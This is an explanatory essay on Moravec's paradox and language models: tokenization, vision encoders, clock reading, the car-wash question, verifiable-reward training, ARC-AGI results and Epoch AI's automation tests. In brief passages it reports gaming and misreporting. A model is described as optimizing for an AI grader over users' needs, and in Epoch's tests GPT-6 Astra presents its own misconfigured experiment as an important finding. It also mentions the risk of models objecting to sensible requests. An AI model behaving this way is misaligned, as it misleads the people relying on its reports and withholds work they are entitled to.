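Language models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". They have also lost track of lines that a child could follow with a finger, and advised people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to the car wash. People cite all of these mistakes as examples of Moravec's paradox, but the mistakes have different causes. A shortage of data may explain why robots struggle with shirts, but it can hardly explain the miscounting, because the models' training text is full of correctly spelled words.

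### Letters hidden inside tokens

Most developers choose a model's tokens with a procedure called byte-pair encoding, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains with the strawberry example. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text and makes that pair a new token. It then repeats the search many thousands of times, so "e" and "r" might merge early and "berry" much later. A typical split of "strawberry" is:

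str | aw | berry

The model receives only a number for each token, which it uses to look up a longer list of numbers. In Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen lists a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, with 5,120 numbers for each. A person can count the r's in "berry" by looking at it. The model has to have learned that this token contains two, that "str" contains one and that "aw" contains none, and then add them up:

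1 + 0 + 2 = 3

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that adding up a letter's counts in a word's tokens always gives the correct total, because every letter of a word belongs to exactly one token. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store how often each letter occurs in each token. Tokens therefore hide the letters but preserve the information needed to count them.

Models do learn much of this information, but they cannot always use it. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that models can spell words letter by letter, yet struggle to identify individual letters within them. The numbers that a model first looks up for a token do not fully encode its letters, especially those after the first. The network reconstructs the rest in its middle and later layers. The paper concludes that models learn spelling as a separate task, and that success at it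 does not extend to unfamiliar tasks such as spelling backwards.

Some small models can hardly count. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the LLaMA 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to nearly every question, while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly over the options.

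*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven larger or better-known models, the newest from late 2024, on 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. The prompt allowed only a number as the answer, so the models could not spell the word out first.

| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | s in "mississippi" (4) | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" (5) | 48.0% | 65.5% |
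| Find a letter's first position, counting from 0 | e in "cheese" (2) | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position, counting from 0 | n in "cinnamon" (7) | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four types. Part of the reason may be that most letters in a short word occur only once, so "1" is a good guess. GPT-4o miscounted letters more often when the true count was higher (a correlation of −0.34 with accuracy), but the number of tokens in the word was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.01). Tokens mattered more for finding a letter's position. GPT-4o was right less often when the letter was inside a long token, though this correlation was also modest, at about −0.25.

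Uzan and Pinter therefore consider tokenization a weak explanation for counting errors. But every model in the study reads tokens, so the results compare different ways of splitting words and cannot show how well the same models would count if they received single letters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) comes closer to testing this because it changes how a trained model's input is split. It found that models can use what they know about the letters in their tokens, and that a different split may improve their results.

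A model can also change how a word is split into tokens by writing it out as s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y. Each letter then becomes its own token, and the model can count them one at a time. Alternatively, it can write a line of code that counts the letters. Uzan and Pinter say both methods help somewhat. Models that reason before they answer can spell the word out without being asked, and in March 2026 *From Tokens To Agents* described the strawberry failure as having persisted "until recently".

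### Likely and unlikely text

Tokens are only part of the problem, because a model's accuracy also depends on how probable the right answer is as a piece of text. R. Thomas McCoy, Shunyu Yao and colleagues showed this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The rule was the same in both cases, and a person applying it letter by letter would hardly notice the difference.

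Training teaches a language model to favour text that resembles what people write, so when it is unsure of a letter in a message, it tends to answer with a familiar phrase. This makes it more likely to be right when the message is a familiar phrase and more likely to be wrong otherwise. In 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was much more accurate than earlier models but still did better on likely text.

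Language models still had trouble copying unlikely strings exactly in 2026. In *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), 23 models had to reproduce strings of nine symbols, such as slashes, brackets, underscores and spaces, from an image. They got 37% of the strings right on average, and the best model got 75%. Belotti and colleagues say that models tend to alter or reformat such strings without mentioning it. This fits the tendency to produce likely text, although some models may have misread the image.

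### How a picture reaches the model

A language model that accepts pictures needs a second network, called an image encoder. The usual design cuts the picture into small square patches. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The encoder turns these into a new list of numbers that also reflects the other patches, so a patch of brown fur can be represented as part of a dog. It then passes the lists for all the patches to the language model, which handles them much like text tokens.

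Detail can disappear at several stages. Many systems first shrink large pictures, so a line four pixels wide in a 2,048 by 2,048 picture becomes one pixel wide at 512 by 512. Some systems also merge neighbouring patches to save computation. Detail can also be lost because developers often train encoders to match pictures with captions, and a caption is far more likely to mention a clock on the wall than the angle of its minute hand.

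Following a line is particularly hard because the line may run through dozens of patches, and the model has to connect each piece to the right one next to it. If the encoder records that two lines cross in a patch but not their exact directions, the model can't tell from that record which way each line continues.

In one puzzle from *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the task is to match each object to its bin. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to yellow and the apple core's to green. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described the cup's line as running down the left side, along the bottom and up to the green bin. It then followed the apple core's line to blue and gave the newspaper the remaining bin, yellow. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model switched lines at a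 crossing, which swapped its answers for the cup and the apple core.

They blame the translation of shapes into words. A person compares two outlines directly, whereas a model tries to describe each one, and "a shoulder on the left" fits many different outlines. But this account rests on reading the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. Chen and colleagues also gave three image generators similar puzzles to solve by drawing on the picture, and none of them solved a single maze or line-connecting puzzle. If words were the only obstacle, drawing should have helped. (The generators may have had other weaknesses, so the result does not rule the explanation out.)

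*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that cutting a picture into patches breaks up continuous lines. It also describes a mistake that resembles the cipher result. When a picture shows a cat with five legs, models often say it has four, which is right for cats in general but wrong for the picture.

### Models and children

BabyVision consists of 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, such as finding a matching shape, following a line or counting blocks in a stack. Sixteen adults got 94.1% right. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%. Counting blocks was among the hardest tasks for the models, with a best score of 20.5%, while the adults got every answer right.

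Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. Each question is worth five percentage points and all the children came from one school, so the age comparisons are rough at best.

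KidVis reports a similar result from an even smaller human sample. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 out of 100 on ten kinds of task, compared with 67.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 82 on tasks that use visual memory but only 48 on those that involve following a path or searching in order.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used much better data on children. Its six tasks had already gone through the checks that psychologists apply to tests, and 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany had taken them. The models did fairly well at vocabulary, understanding sentences and mathematics, but badly at completing visual patterns. In the mental rotation task, which involves telling a rotated copy of a shape from a mirror image, every model scored at about chance level.

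Among the six tasks, those that were harder for children also tended to be harder for models, and the agreement was closer for better models. This counts against the strong reading of Moravec's paradox, though six tasks are very few. The tasks came from a general battery for measuring children's development, whereas Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for skills that young children have and models might lack. Within each task, the agreement was positive but small. For example, children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions, and children found flat shapes easier to rotate while models did better with solid ones.

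The studies also disagree about whether larger models do better on visual questions. Wang and colleagues found little benefit from size, but most of the open models they compared scored below 40, so a trend would be hard to detect. Tan and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate. Chen and colleagues found that scores within one model family rose unevenly, from 14.6% for the smallest model to 22.2% for the largest.

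Training has made a larger difference. Qwen's own tests from August 2026 include two models of the same size on BabyVision:

| Model | Score on BabyVision |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with "CI", apparently a code interpreter | 85.6% |

With a code interpreter, a model can run programs that enlarge part of a picture or trace a line point by point in the original image, so it no longer depends entirely on the encoder. The 20-point gain suggests that the encoding still loses useful detail, or that the model does not fully use what it receives. But the newer model gained 37 points without a code interpreter. Qwen describes it as built on the same architectural foundation as the earlier Qwen3.5, so patches cannot have been the main obstacle for the older model. Some of the 37-point gain may come from practice on similar puzzles, which would help less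 with other kinds of pictures.

Progress in other areas also has not brought equal progress in vision. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly but only 12.6% of the BabyVision questions.

### Reading a clock

According to IPTC (2026), a research centre in Madrid, a model reading a clock must find the hands, judge their directions and convert these into a time. A mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. For instance, a model that confuses the two hands at three o'clock will read the time as a quarter past twelve.

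Models from early 2025 misread even plain clock faces. In *Lost in Time* (2025), all seven models misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, but only one misread 12:00. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, think the likely cause is that training data contain too few clocks showing different times. Watches in advertisements, for example, usually show about ten past ten. The angles of the hands may also matter, since 3:00, 6:00, 9:00 and 12:00, when both hands are vertical or horizontal, were all among the easier times.

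In ClockBench, a harder test, models must decide whether a clock shows a possible time and, if so, read everything it displays, which may include seconds and the date. They also answer questions about turning a hand or changing the time zone.

| Source of the figures | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, September 2025 | 89.1% | 13.3% |
| Later leaderboard | 90.7% | 39.4% |
| 2026 AI Index | 90.1% | 50.1% |

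The first row comes from The Decoder, a technology news site, the second from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, and the third from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

On the leaderboard, two models scored lower when they reasoned at length. Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version but 14.4% in its reasoning version, and GPT-5 scored 32.8% in its chat version but 11.1% at high reasoning effort. Writing out more steps cannot restore an angle that the encoder failed to record, which would explain why reasoning did not help, but not why the scores were so much lower. The versions may differ in other ways. On BabyVision, by contrast, reasoning gave the largest Qwen3-VL model a small advantage, 22.2% against 19.5%.

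### Adding numbers and counting zeros

Belotti and colleagues tested whether 23 AI models could do eight tasks designed to require effort from volunteers in economics experiments. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and only exact answers counted.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Find the two numbers in a grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
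| Decode a string with a lookup table | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Type out distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copy a string of symbols | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Complete a small Sudoku | 25.0% |

All the tasks in the table reached the models as images of a web page, so even models with perfect scores in addition had to read the numbers from a picture. The table is therefore not a simple contrast between arithmetic and sight, especially as Sudoku is mostly a reasoning problem. Counting the zeros is a better example of a visual weakness, because it requires no knowledge beyond the difference between 0 and 1.

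A model can recognize a zero and still score low on this task, because small errors add up, as they do when a robot folds a shirt. If a model reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, it will read all 150 correctly only 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 22% of the time. Its total will be right slightly more often, because two opposite mistakes can cancel out. People lose count in long tables too.

The set-up also made long tasks harder, because Belotti and colleagues limited each attempt to 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, and marked longer attempts as wrong. A model that listed 150 digits with a running total would use up much of that limit. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly in 85% of its attempts, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus.

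Later models are better at counting objects in pictures. *Qwen3.7 Plus vs Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reports that in tests by the computer-vision company Roboflow, the first model scored 50.0 for counting and the second scored 81.1.

### The car wash

Language models can get everyday questions wrong even when they receive every word intact. In one well-known example, the user says that a car wash is 50 metres from home and asks whether to drive or walk there. Gemini and DeepSeek both recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

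People who ask whether to walk or drive 50 metres nearly always need to get only themselves there, so the likely reply is to walk. A car wash is useless without the car, but the question leaves this out. Both models compared convenience and efficiency, and one added that driving would make sense only for someone who had difficulty walking.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call this salience bias, meaning that prominent details distract a model from an unstated requirement. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items of four kinds:

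- A tool lacks a necessary property, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water.
- The setting prevents the action, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water.
- The plan defies time or the body, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- The user offers something that only resembles what the rules require, such as a photograph of banknotes as payment.

The items in SaliTrap contain an average of six numbers each, such as prices and distances, that can prompt a model to calculate. Unlike the car-wash question, which has a good answer (driving), these items describe plans that cannot work. To pass, a model must point out the problem and decline to produce a plan or calculation that ignores it.

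The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this 54.8% of the time, and eight did so less than 30% of the time. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Identified the problem and declined | Mentioned the problem but complied | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |

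(Wu and colleagues define the last column as answers that never object. But the three columns already add up to almost 100%, so it probably also includes answers that object only after a long calculation.)

These percentages are a poor guide to how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept an item only if a model had failed it, and had items rewritten when the problem was too easy to spot. They selected items using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also among the 12 models in the results. This puts these four at a disadvantage compared with the other eight. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 took the first two places despite this, which makes their ranking more impressive, but their scores are still likely to be lower than they would be on a fair sample.

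### Knowledge that a model does not apply

Wu and colleagues tested whether models plan to do things like carry water in a slotted spoon because they don't know that the water will run out. They returned to cases in which four models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked again in three ways. One version hinted that the plan might not be feasible, another stated the problem outright, and the third asked about the underlying fact without the story or the numbers. Each of the four models handled more than 90% of these cases correctly in the second and third versions.

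The third version is the most informative, because the second gives the answer away. But the experiment covers only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so it is unsurprising that the model had the relevant knowledge. The experiment does not test whether models also had it in the larger group of cases where they never objected.

A second experiment partly fills this gap. Wu and colleagues reran the whole benchmark on two models with a general instruction to check first whether the task was physically feasible. Both models avoided many more of the traps, even though the instruction did not reveal what was wrong with any particular item. In many cases, then, they must already have had the knowledge but not used it. Requiring the models to write a formal verdict on feasibility first helped less, perhaps because they sometimes wrote the verdict but did not act on it.

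This remedy may also lead models to object to sensible requests. Every item in SaliTrap contains an impossible plan, so a model that objects to everything can only score higher. A fair test would include sensible requests and count how often the instruction causes such objections.

Newer models scored higher in two of the families in the study. Claude Opus rose from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in 4.7, and GPT rose from 41.2% in 5.4 to 45.5% in 5.5. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 14.4%, well below the older R1. The strongest models in the study date from April 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since. Their high scores on *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that they make fewer everyday mistakes, but few of the exam's questions hide an impossible plan behind a calculation.

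### Missing, unused and unreliable abilities

A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the necessary ability, have it but not apply it, or apply it only some of the time. An average score does not distinguish between these cases.

Repeating a question shows whether a model's ability is unreliable. If the model fails every time, researchers can change the conditions, for example by removing distracting numbers, asking it to check its assumptions or letting it spell out a word. If it then succeeds, it already had the ability, as long as the change did not give away the answer. The slotted spoon is one such case, as is a letter count that becomes correct once the model writes the letters separately.

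Failure under every condition tested is weaker evidence, because nobody can try every prompt and a different one might have worked. Mental rotation is the best candidate for a missing ability here, since models of many sizes from several companies all did about as well as guessing. But the BabyVision scores show that an apparently missing ability can appear in the next version of a model.

A model can count letters correctly by running a program. This solves the user's problem, but it does not show that the network could count the letters unaided. The network may therefore lack an ability that the whole system has.

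The remedy depends on whether the ability is missing, unused or unreliable. A missing ability calls for new training, a better encoder or a tool, while a change of wording may be enough for an unused one. For an unreliable ability, a user can ask several times and take the most common answer. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, at least three of five answers will be right about 94% of the time. Repeating the question does not help if the model always gives the same wrong answers to the same 20% of questions.

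## Automatic checking and which skills get trained

When a model fails at a task some or all of the time, developers can try to train it to do better. This is much cheaper when a program can check the answers. The result of the check, such as a passed test or a valid proof, then serves as a training signal called a verifiable reward. Developers widely adopted these rewards after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its reasoning model R1. Training with verifiable rewards also suggests another explanation for Moravec's paradox. Machines may do well at mathematics and programming because answers in those subjects are easy to check, and it may be a coincidence that people find the same subjects hard.

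### How a check becomes a skill

DeepSeek's version works in five steps:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times. The attempts differ because its choice of tokens is partly random.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward *r*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average, r̄, and divides by the group's standard deviation, *s*. The result is the attempt's advantage, A = (r − r̄) / s.
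4. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in an attempt become more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger *A* means a larger change.
5. The updated model moves on to other problems, and the cycle repeats many times.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

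Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer. A correct attempt gets full credit even if it contains a useless step, but useless steps appear about as often in wrong attempts, so their effects mostly cancel out over many problems. When DeepSeek trained a model this way without first giving it worked examples, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

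The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8% chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts. This training should therefore improve skills the model already has but performs unreliably much more than skills it lacks.

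Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Trained models solved more problems than the originals when each had one attempt per problem, but the originals solved more when both had many attempts. The training had mainly made the models more consistent at things they could already do occasionally. This may not hold for the much longer training runs of 2026, in which developers can also start with easy problems and raise the difficulty as the model improves.

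### Tasks with and without a checker

Proofs, code and games suit the method for slightly different reasons. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. A programmer can write tests once and run them on a million programs. In chess, the rules settle who won, so a program can learn from games against itself without anyone judging individual moves. (Running in simulation suits robots for a similar reason, because the simulator can report how far the robot got before it fell.)

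| Task | What a program can check | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step is valid | Whether the theorem is interesting |
| Computer code | Whether it passes the tests | Faults the tests don't cover, and whether others can maintain the code |
| Chess | Who won | Nothing that matters for winning |
| Legal argument | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument is sound and would persuade a court |
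| Choice of research question | Whether the same title already exists | Whether the answer will matter |

A court may take months to rule on a legal argument, and the ruling is a poor training reward because the facts of the case can make a good argument lose or a bad one win. The choice of a research question is even harder to reward, because it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking, and nobody finds out what the same team would have discovered with a different one.

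In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan suggests that this lack of checkers, which he calls verifiers, may limit machine reasoning. AI became good at chess by getting immediate, accurate feedback on an enormous number of games, but it cannot write millions of legal arguments and get the same kind of feedback. He adds that a lack of knowledge may be another limit, since reasoning cannot make up for what medicine has yet to discover. Both limits also apply to people, so on this view the explanation has nothing to do with biology.

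Narayanan offers this as speculation. It gives a good reason why AI should far surpass people at chess but not at law. It explains less well why a machine would be worse than a lawyer, since lawyers don't get instant verdicts on millions of arguments either. Language models also already write passable legal arguments, having learned to do so from existing text and people's ratings.

Where no automatic check exists, developers can use a second model to grade answers against a list of criteria. The trained model then learns to satisfy the grader, which may differ from doing the job well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes something like this in GPT-6.2 Astra. He considers the model excellent at very hard problems and at producing output an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement,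 and it does not establish how OpenAI trained the model.

A check also has to be cheap enough to repeat many times in training. Researchers can measure fairly exactly whether a new training technique improves a model, but each measurement may require training a model. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a technique as good as one from a recent human paper the agents had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The task had a clear numerical score, so the lack of a checker cannot fully explain the result. But at that price, no developer can let a model practise on a million such projects.

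### Whether the training carries over

Training on checkable problems could still improve work that no program can check, if it teaches general habits such as looking for mistakes or trying a second approach. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They compared more than 20 open models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other subjects, whereas imitating worked solutions often made it worse at them.

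So training with verifiable rewards in one subject can help in others, and the training method seems to matter as much as the training data. But the other subjects included science questions, coding and following instructions, where researchers can mostly score the answers automatically. The study provides little evidence about legal judgement or the choice of research questions. Evidence on such tasks is scarce, and training on them is difficult, because a qualified person has to read every answer.

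### Puzzles for people

The ARC-AGI series is a useful test because its puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, yet a program can check every answer. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right.

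*Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) describes an example from the first version. The grids contain small shapes, each a two-by-two square with one cell missing, and the rule is to fill in that cell. Most people see this almost at once, without being told that the shapes are incomplete squares.

The makers' claim that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-2, the second version, is weaker than it may sound. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle and at least two solved it, so a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would still count as solvable. On ARC-AGI-1, people in general averaged only about 64%. The puzzles need no special knowledge, but many of them are harder for people than recognizing a cup.

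ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *Tu93*, for instance, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games become more complicated as they go on. In the early set that *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes, each game had 8 to 10 levels, and each new level added mechanics.

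ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played the game *tu93* when it could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find a way through the maze. It then wrote another for fighting the guards, a third to predict where the patrols would go and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. In other games it kept notes in its own shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the order of the next few moves.

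### The scores

On ARC-AGI-2, the best systems went from almost nothing to near-perfect scores in 18 months. The first score below comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) by Chollet and colleagues, and the Claude Opus 4.5 score comes from ARC Prize (2025). Mowshowitz quotes the GPT-6.2 Astra result. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both years' contest results, which come from programs that ran offline on limited hardware.

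| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| November 2025 | Contest winner | 24.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.3% |

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. Buntz (2026), in *Research & Development World*, reports the best score at launch, and The Decoder reports the two mid-year scores. The September scores are ARC Prize's own. Mowshowitz reports Claude's November scores in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

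| Date | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

GPT-6 Astra also played efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. If anything, the comparison favours people, because it leaves out everyone who gave up or failed. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Before this, ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions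 than people even after they learned to finish the games.

### How much the setup matters

The setup is the program that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and its hidden reasoning disappears between requests. The adapted setup preserves that reasoning and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so the model can continue it. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% in the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort, including none, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup.

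OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture, yet did badly at simple puzzle games. A good part of this apparent case of Moravec's paradox came from the setup, which let the model keep very little of its earlier reasoning. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

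The adapted setup allows a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models, because all the models are tested the same way. Chollet told The Decoder that he accepts different settings for different companies as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

But the setup cannot explain the whole rise. On the standard setup, the best score went from 0.5% to 79% in eight months. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% a few weeks later. OpenAI tested Sol and ARC Prize tested Astra, so the tests may differ in other ways, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of about 60 points.

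### General improvement or practice on the test

One commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* attributes much of the rise to targeted training. The commenter argues that once a benchmark becomes famous, AI companies build training environments that resemble it, so a high score no longer indicates the other abilities one would expect. The commenter notes that models did poorly again on each new version of ARC-AGI. They reached 85% on the first version in December 2024, but o3 got only 3% on the second the following May. The post's author replies that models learn the whole category of problem a puzzle represents, and that the third version, which uses games, is a different and more demanding category.

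The drops are weaker evidence than they seem. Benchmark makers release a new version because models have become good at the old one, and they make the new one hard for current models. Scores would therefore fall at each release even if models were improving at every skill.

ARC Prize keeps most of its test puzzles unpublished, which makes the answers hard to memorize, but developers can still train models on similar puzzles. A program can generate any number of new grids and rules, and another can check the answers, so ARC-style puzzles are well suited to training with verifiable rewards. Deliberate effort can produce high scores. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a contest system that scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 using an openly available Qwen model, which Frieder compressed to fit on a few graphics processors.

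Frieder's system also shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. It did no training on the test games. During a game, the agents tried short sequences of actions and recorded in files which rules they had confirmed and which they had ruled out. This is the sort of learning that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure. But one of the selected submissions for each contest used weights trained with reinforcement learning, and the whole system was designed for the contest. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

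The best models also improved at the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*. In six months, they went from struggling with it to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The game is very different from ARC-AGI-3, so improvement at both over roughly the same period suggests that the gains came from something broader than practice on ARC puzzles. It may not be much broader, though, since *Slay the Spire* also has fixed rules and clear wins and losses, and players have written a great deal about it.

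ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. It notes that the games are predictable and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, was also impressed, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he predicted that the model would have many problems with open-ended tasks and perform best where answers can be verified.

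### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on open-ended tasks that its staff do regularly. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks over to AI, but it failed at all of them. For a larger test in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather the background information and use the tools that an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the percentage of Epoch's requirements for an employee that the output met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI.

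| Round | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% |

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra differed by 17 points, even though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, most of which have answers that are easy to score. Two models can evidently be equally good at such questions and still differ widely on work that a person has to judge.

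The errors were mostly failures of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about what those models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart crammed with information, while a designer given the same task made a simple one. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

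Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. This fits the idea that checkable skills improve first, but the open-ended tasks may also have been harder for other reasons, such as needing more background knowledge. A model that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so it isn't necessarily about two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

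Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered, so the finding that no model met the standard on any task is partly a result of which tasks were left. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Claude's rise from 65% to 82% also suggests that AI can improve quickly at work without an automatic checker, though a single month and a small set of tasks from one organization are weak evidence of a trend.

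### When a gap becomes a target

A model's low score may reflect what developers have chosen to train, or have so far been able to train, and such a gap can close quickly once it becomes a measurable target. In May 2025, o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2 could reasonably have been taken as a sign that language models lacked something basic that almost everyone has. Eighteen months later, a successor scored 95.8%, still without a body or a childhood. Developers can also lower a model's score on the jaggedness index by training it on the tests where it lags, even if the improvement doesn't extend to anything else.

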